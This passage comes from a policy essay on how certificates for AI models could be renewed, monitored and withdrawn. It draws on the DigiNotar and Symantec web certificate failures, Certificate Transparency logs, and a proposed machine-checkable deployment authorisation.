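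Firm D can also learn something new about a model that hasn't changed. When OpenAI scanned its old training runs, it found that graders had seen the model's reasoning after all, so a certificate for claim 4 would have been false from the day it was issued. Researchers may also discover a danger that none of the tests in claim 3 covers, in which case the claim is still true but is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

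A certifier that withdraws a certificate should publish the reason. If Firm D has replaced a certified model with a newer one, it needs a new certificate but has done nothing wrong. If it hid patient records, everyone who relied on the certificate needs a warning.

Suppose Firm D makes eight changes in a year, and each has a 10% chance of breaking a certified claim. If the changes are independent, the chance that an annual certificate is still true at the end of the year is

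0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Smaller changes don't help much if there are more of them. Ball thinks developers change their weights almost weekly. If each change carried an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of getting through 52 changes without one would be 59%.

### When to check again

| Method | Who triggers it | Cost to Firm D | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Nobody, because the date is on the certificate | About $1 million for each full AAL-2 audit | The certificate may be false for months before it expires |
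| Renewal after defined changes | Firm D, by reporting a change | Perhaps $60,000 a review, or $480,000 for eight | Firm D may call a big change minor |
| Continuous monitoring | Software, with the certifier's staff reading the alerts | Low for fingerprints, high for the model's behaviour | False alarms, and blindness to anything it does not measure |
| Suspension after an incident | The certifier or a regulator, usually after a report from a customer or employee | Lost sales until the certifier decides | Somebody may already have been harmed |

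If the certificate expired every quarter, Firm D would make only two changes before each renewal, and the certificate would have an 81% chance of still being true at the end of a quarter. But four full audits a year would cost $4 million, the entire amount that the certificate adds to the price of one sale.

Reviewing each change is better value. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten broken claims and Firm D fixes them, the risk from each change falls from 10% to 1%. The chance that the certificate is true at the end of the year rises to 92%, for about half a million dollars on top of the annual audit.

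This works only if Firm D reports all eight changes, so the contract should list the changes that require a review, such as new weights, a tool that lets the model act, or a weaker filter. Software can compare fingerprints every day to catch unreported training. Brundage and colleagues' plan for continuous monitoring also covers the model's behaviour, which is harder to measure.

The certifier should suspend a certificate only if an incident casts doubt on a claim it certified. If a nurse reports dangerous dosing advice, every claim about training may still be true. But the certifier has a reason to delay a suspension, because Firm D pays its fees. A deadline would help, such as 14 days to confirm or suspend the certificate.

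### How browsers check a website

Websites have used certificates for decades, and the industry has a lot of experience withdrawing them. When a patient opens a hospital's website, her browser checks a certificate that links the web address to a cryptographic key, which makes it hard for a criminal to impersonate the site.

A company called a **certificate authority** issues the certificate. It first checks that the applicant controls the address, for instance by asking them to put a random value in the address's technical records. The authority then signs the certificate, and the browser accepts the signature if the authority is on the browser's list of trusted authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities on such lists at about 600 in 2011. Any of them could issue a certificate for any website, so an attacker needed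 to break into only one.

That year, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed yearly independent audits. Fox-IT, a security firm that DigiNotar then hired, described the breach in an interim report (Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*). Traces of the hackers' activity began on 17 June. On 19 July a routine check found 128 false certificates. DigiNotar revoked them, and found and revoked more over the next ten days, but did not promptly tell its customers or the government.

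DigiNotar had missed a certificate the hackers created on 10 July for Google's domains. Somebody used it in August, apparently to read the email of people in Iran. Browsers at about 300,000 IP addresses, over 99% of them Iranian, checked the certificate's status before DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. By early September, Fox-IT had counted 531 false certificates.

The Google certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's records, so nobody could be sure that the list of false certificates was complete. DigiNotar's online status service made this worse because it followed the technical standard and returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise. DigiNotar changed this response to "revoked" on 1 September. A status service for AI certificates should treat unknown certificates as invalid from the start.

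Nobody had a list of the certificates to block, so browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. This disrupted many legitimate Dutch websites, and DigiNotar went bankrupt. ENISA noted that hackers had attacked Comodo a few months earlier. Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA suggested that authorities of that size might be too large to fail.

### Publishing every certificate

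The DigiNotar attack led engineers to develop public logs of certificates, a system called Certificate Transparency. It works as follows:

1. The certificate authority checks the applicant and sends a draft certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the draft, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the final certificate.
4. Chrome and Safari require at least two promises before they accept it.
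5. Anyone can search the logs. A website owner who finds a certificate that he never ordered can raise the alarm.

The logs use a tree of fingerprints, like the one proposed for Firm D's dataset, so outsiders can detect any attempt to delete or backdate an entry.

Public logs help catch unauthorised certificates only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the infrastructure company Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates appeared in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service. But Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it missed them because its alerts did not cover numerical addresses, it received too many alerts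 to review, and it had not switched them on for all of its own sites. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused the certificates.

A log of AI certificates would be small enough for one person to read. It could include each certificate's claims and exclusions, and any refusal or withdrawal. A website owner can check a log of web certificates for any he didn't order, but a hospital reading about claim 2 can't tell whether Firm D used a fifteenth dataset. Firm D's employees might know, so the log should include instructions for reporting a false claim confidentially.

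### How Symantec lost its business

Symantec was a much larger authority than DigiNotar. In September 2015, Google staff searching the logs found that one of Symantec's brands had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google then found several more using the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had ever registered. Google told Symantec to explain why it had missed so many improper certificates, undergo an outside security audit and log every new certificate from June 2016.

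In January 2017, a member of the public pointed out further questionable certificates. The number under investigation rose from 127 to at least 30,000, because Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Google decided it could no longer trust Symantec.

Symantec had issued more than 30% of the website certificates valid in January 2015, so blocking them all immediately would have caused errors across the web. In its proposal, reproduced in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017), Google warned that repeated errors teach people to ignore security warnings, and that users would blame the browser if only one browser blocked Symantec. Google therefore discussed its plan in public and agreed on most of the dates with Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

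The plan had two main stages. In April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging them all. In October 2018, it would reject nearly all the rest. Google avoided the end of the year because many companies freeze changes to their websites then. Chrome carried out the withdrawal in stages, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec arranged to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Even a very large authority could lose Chrome's trust, but it took 21 months from the public complaint to the last stage.

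Google also argued that certificates with shorter lives limit how long a mistake can do harm. Browser makers and certificate authorities have since adopted that idea for all website certificates. According to *47-Day TLS Certificates*, they voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum life from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, and the limit has been 200 days since March 2026. Software can renew these certificates automatically. If Firm D needed a full audit every 47 days, it would pay about $8 million a year for about eight audits. Only the parts that a machine can check, such as claim 5, could have such a short life.

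### Who could refuse an AI certificate

Browser makers could discipline Symantec because a few companies controlled the software most people used. They could reject its certificates without persuading millions of users, and website owners could buy replacements elsewhere. A warning alone would probably not have been enough. ENISA reports that when a New Zealand bank accidentally let its certificate expire, all but one of 300 users dismissed the browser's warning.

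Nobody in AI has quite this position. Cloud companies come closest, since they run models for many customers and could refuse to host an uncertified one. But Google and Microsoft also develop models, so they would be judging their competitors. They might also hesitate to turn away a customer that rents thousands of chips.

Large buyers are a more promising place to start. Microsoft's purchasing software already checks suppliers' certificates before it allows a contract. If several companies and public health systems used similar software and a shared list of trusted certifiers, they could all stop accepting a bad certifier's work on the same day. They would still need to agree on the evidence, and smaller customers could ignore their decision.

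Replacing an AI certificate is also much harder than replacing a website's. Suppose a certifier with 14 clients loses everyone's trust, and its three competitors can each take only two more clients a year. The last client would wait more than two years for a new certificate, through no fault of its own. The buyers should therefore copy Google's approach. They could reject the certifier's new certificates immediately, then set deadlines for replacing the old ones, starting with those with the weakest evidence.

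### Certificates that software can check

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check automatically. It would authorise one use of a system in one place, such as helping with diagnosis in a particular hospital. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. The system would pass only if every score reached a threshold, so a high score for records could not make up for a low score for human control.

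The signed certificate would include the permitted use, any conditions, an expiry date, its revocation status and a fingerprint of the evidence. The issuer could suspend or revoke it if there was a serious incident, the evidence turned out to be wrong, the system changed too much or a regulator raised the thresholds. It would announce any suspension or revocation in a public log. Saparning expects insurers to be the main enforcers, because a company that used a system with a revoked certificate would lose its cover.

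The outline is reasonable, but the details need work. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires a high score to pass. Read literally, this would reject the safest systems, so he presumably means the scale to run the other way. He also claims that fingerprints would expose fake audits, but a fingerprint only shows whether someone altered a report after it was signed. An invented report would still have a valid fingerprint. Saparning calls the paper a blueprint and reports no working system or trial.

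Other researchers are working on how to withdraw an AI agent's permission to act, rather than a certificate of how it was developed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that, at common law, a company may remain bound by its agent's deals with people who have not heard that it revoked the agent's authority. It proposes sending the revocation directly to those people's computers, which would then refuse to deal with the agent. A certifier could likewise send withdrawal notices directly to hospitals, so that they would not have to keep checking a website. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) studies how to revoke permission when an agent has already delegated work that is still running.

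Some parts for a revocable process certificate already exist. AICert and *AIBoMGen* can sign records of small training jobs, and logs of website certificates show how to publish certificates and withdrawals. But no such process certificates are on sale, so nobody has tested whether hospitals would act on a withdrawal.

### Checking the certifier every year

Symantec's first count of its own mistakes was far too low, so a certifier should not be the only one to investigate its failures. A second body should recheck some of its work every year, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The sample should include older certificates that are still in force, since a certifier may have improved its methods without correcting its early work.

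Once the second body finds a serious mistake, it should recheck more of the certifier's work. Suppose the certifier has 40 other certificates in force and four of them are wrong. Rechecking 10 at random gives a 70% chance of finding at least one wrong certificate, and rechecking 20 gives a 95% chance. Twenty full audits would cost $20 million, so the second body would have to recheck only the claims most likely to share the same fault.

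Certifiers should also record the results of these repeat checks in the public log. If only one certifier did this, it would look worse than a competitor that hid its mistakes, so a licensing authority should require all certifiers to do it.

If the authority then revokes a certifier's licence, as California's new law will allow, it has to decide what happens to the certifier's existing certificates, and it needs the evidence behind them to do so. A bankrupt certifier may not be available to answer questions, and DigiNotar's records were incomplete even while it was open. Each certifier could deposit an encrypted copy of its evidence with another body when it issues a certificate, though Firm D would want strict limits on who could open it.

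### When the model is already everywhere

Suppose 200 hospitals use Firm D's model when the certifier discovers that claim 2 was false. The certifier should withdraw the certificate immediately, but the hospitals may not be able to stop using the model that day because their doctors depend on it. Switching it off suddenly could harm more patients than leaving it on for a month, and this risk will also put the certifier under pressure to keep quiet about the false claim.

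It would help if the certifier decided only whether the claim is true, and the hospitals and their regulator decided how quickly to replace the model. Google gave website owners almost nine months' notice of its first deadline. A hospital could prepare by testing a second model and writing a right to switch into its contract with Firm D.

Withdrawal is much weaker if Firm D has published the weights for anyone to download. The firm cannot delete other people's copies, and it may not know who has them. Further training also changes a copy's fingerprint, so a search for the new fingerprint would not find the withdrawn certificate. Programs that run AI models could check a status list first, as browsers do, but users can choose a program that doesn't check. A hospital could still refuse to use the model, but withdrawal would not stop someone who wants help making a pathogen from using it. The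 certifier therefore has to finish testing for dangerous capabilities before a developer publishes a model's weights.
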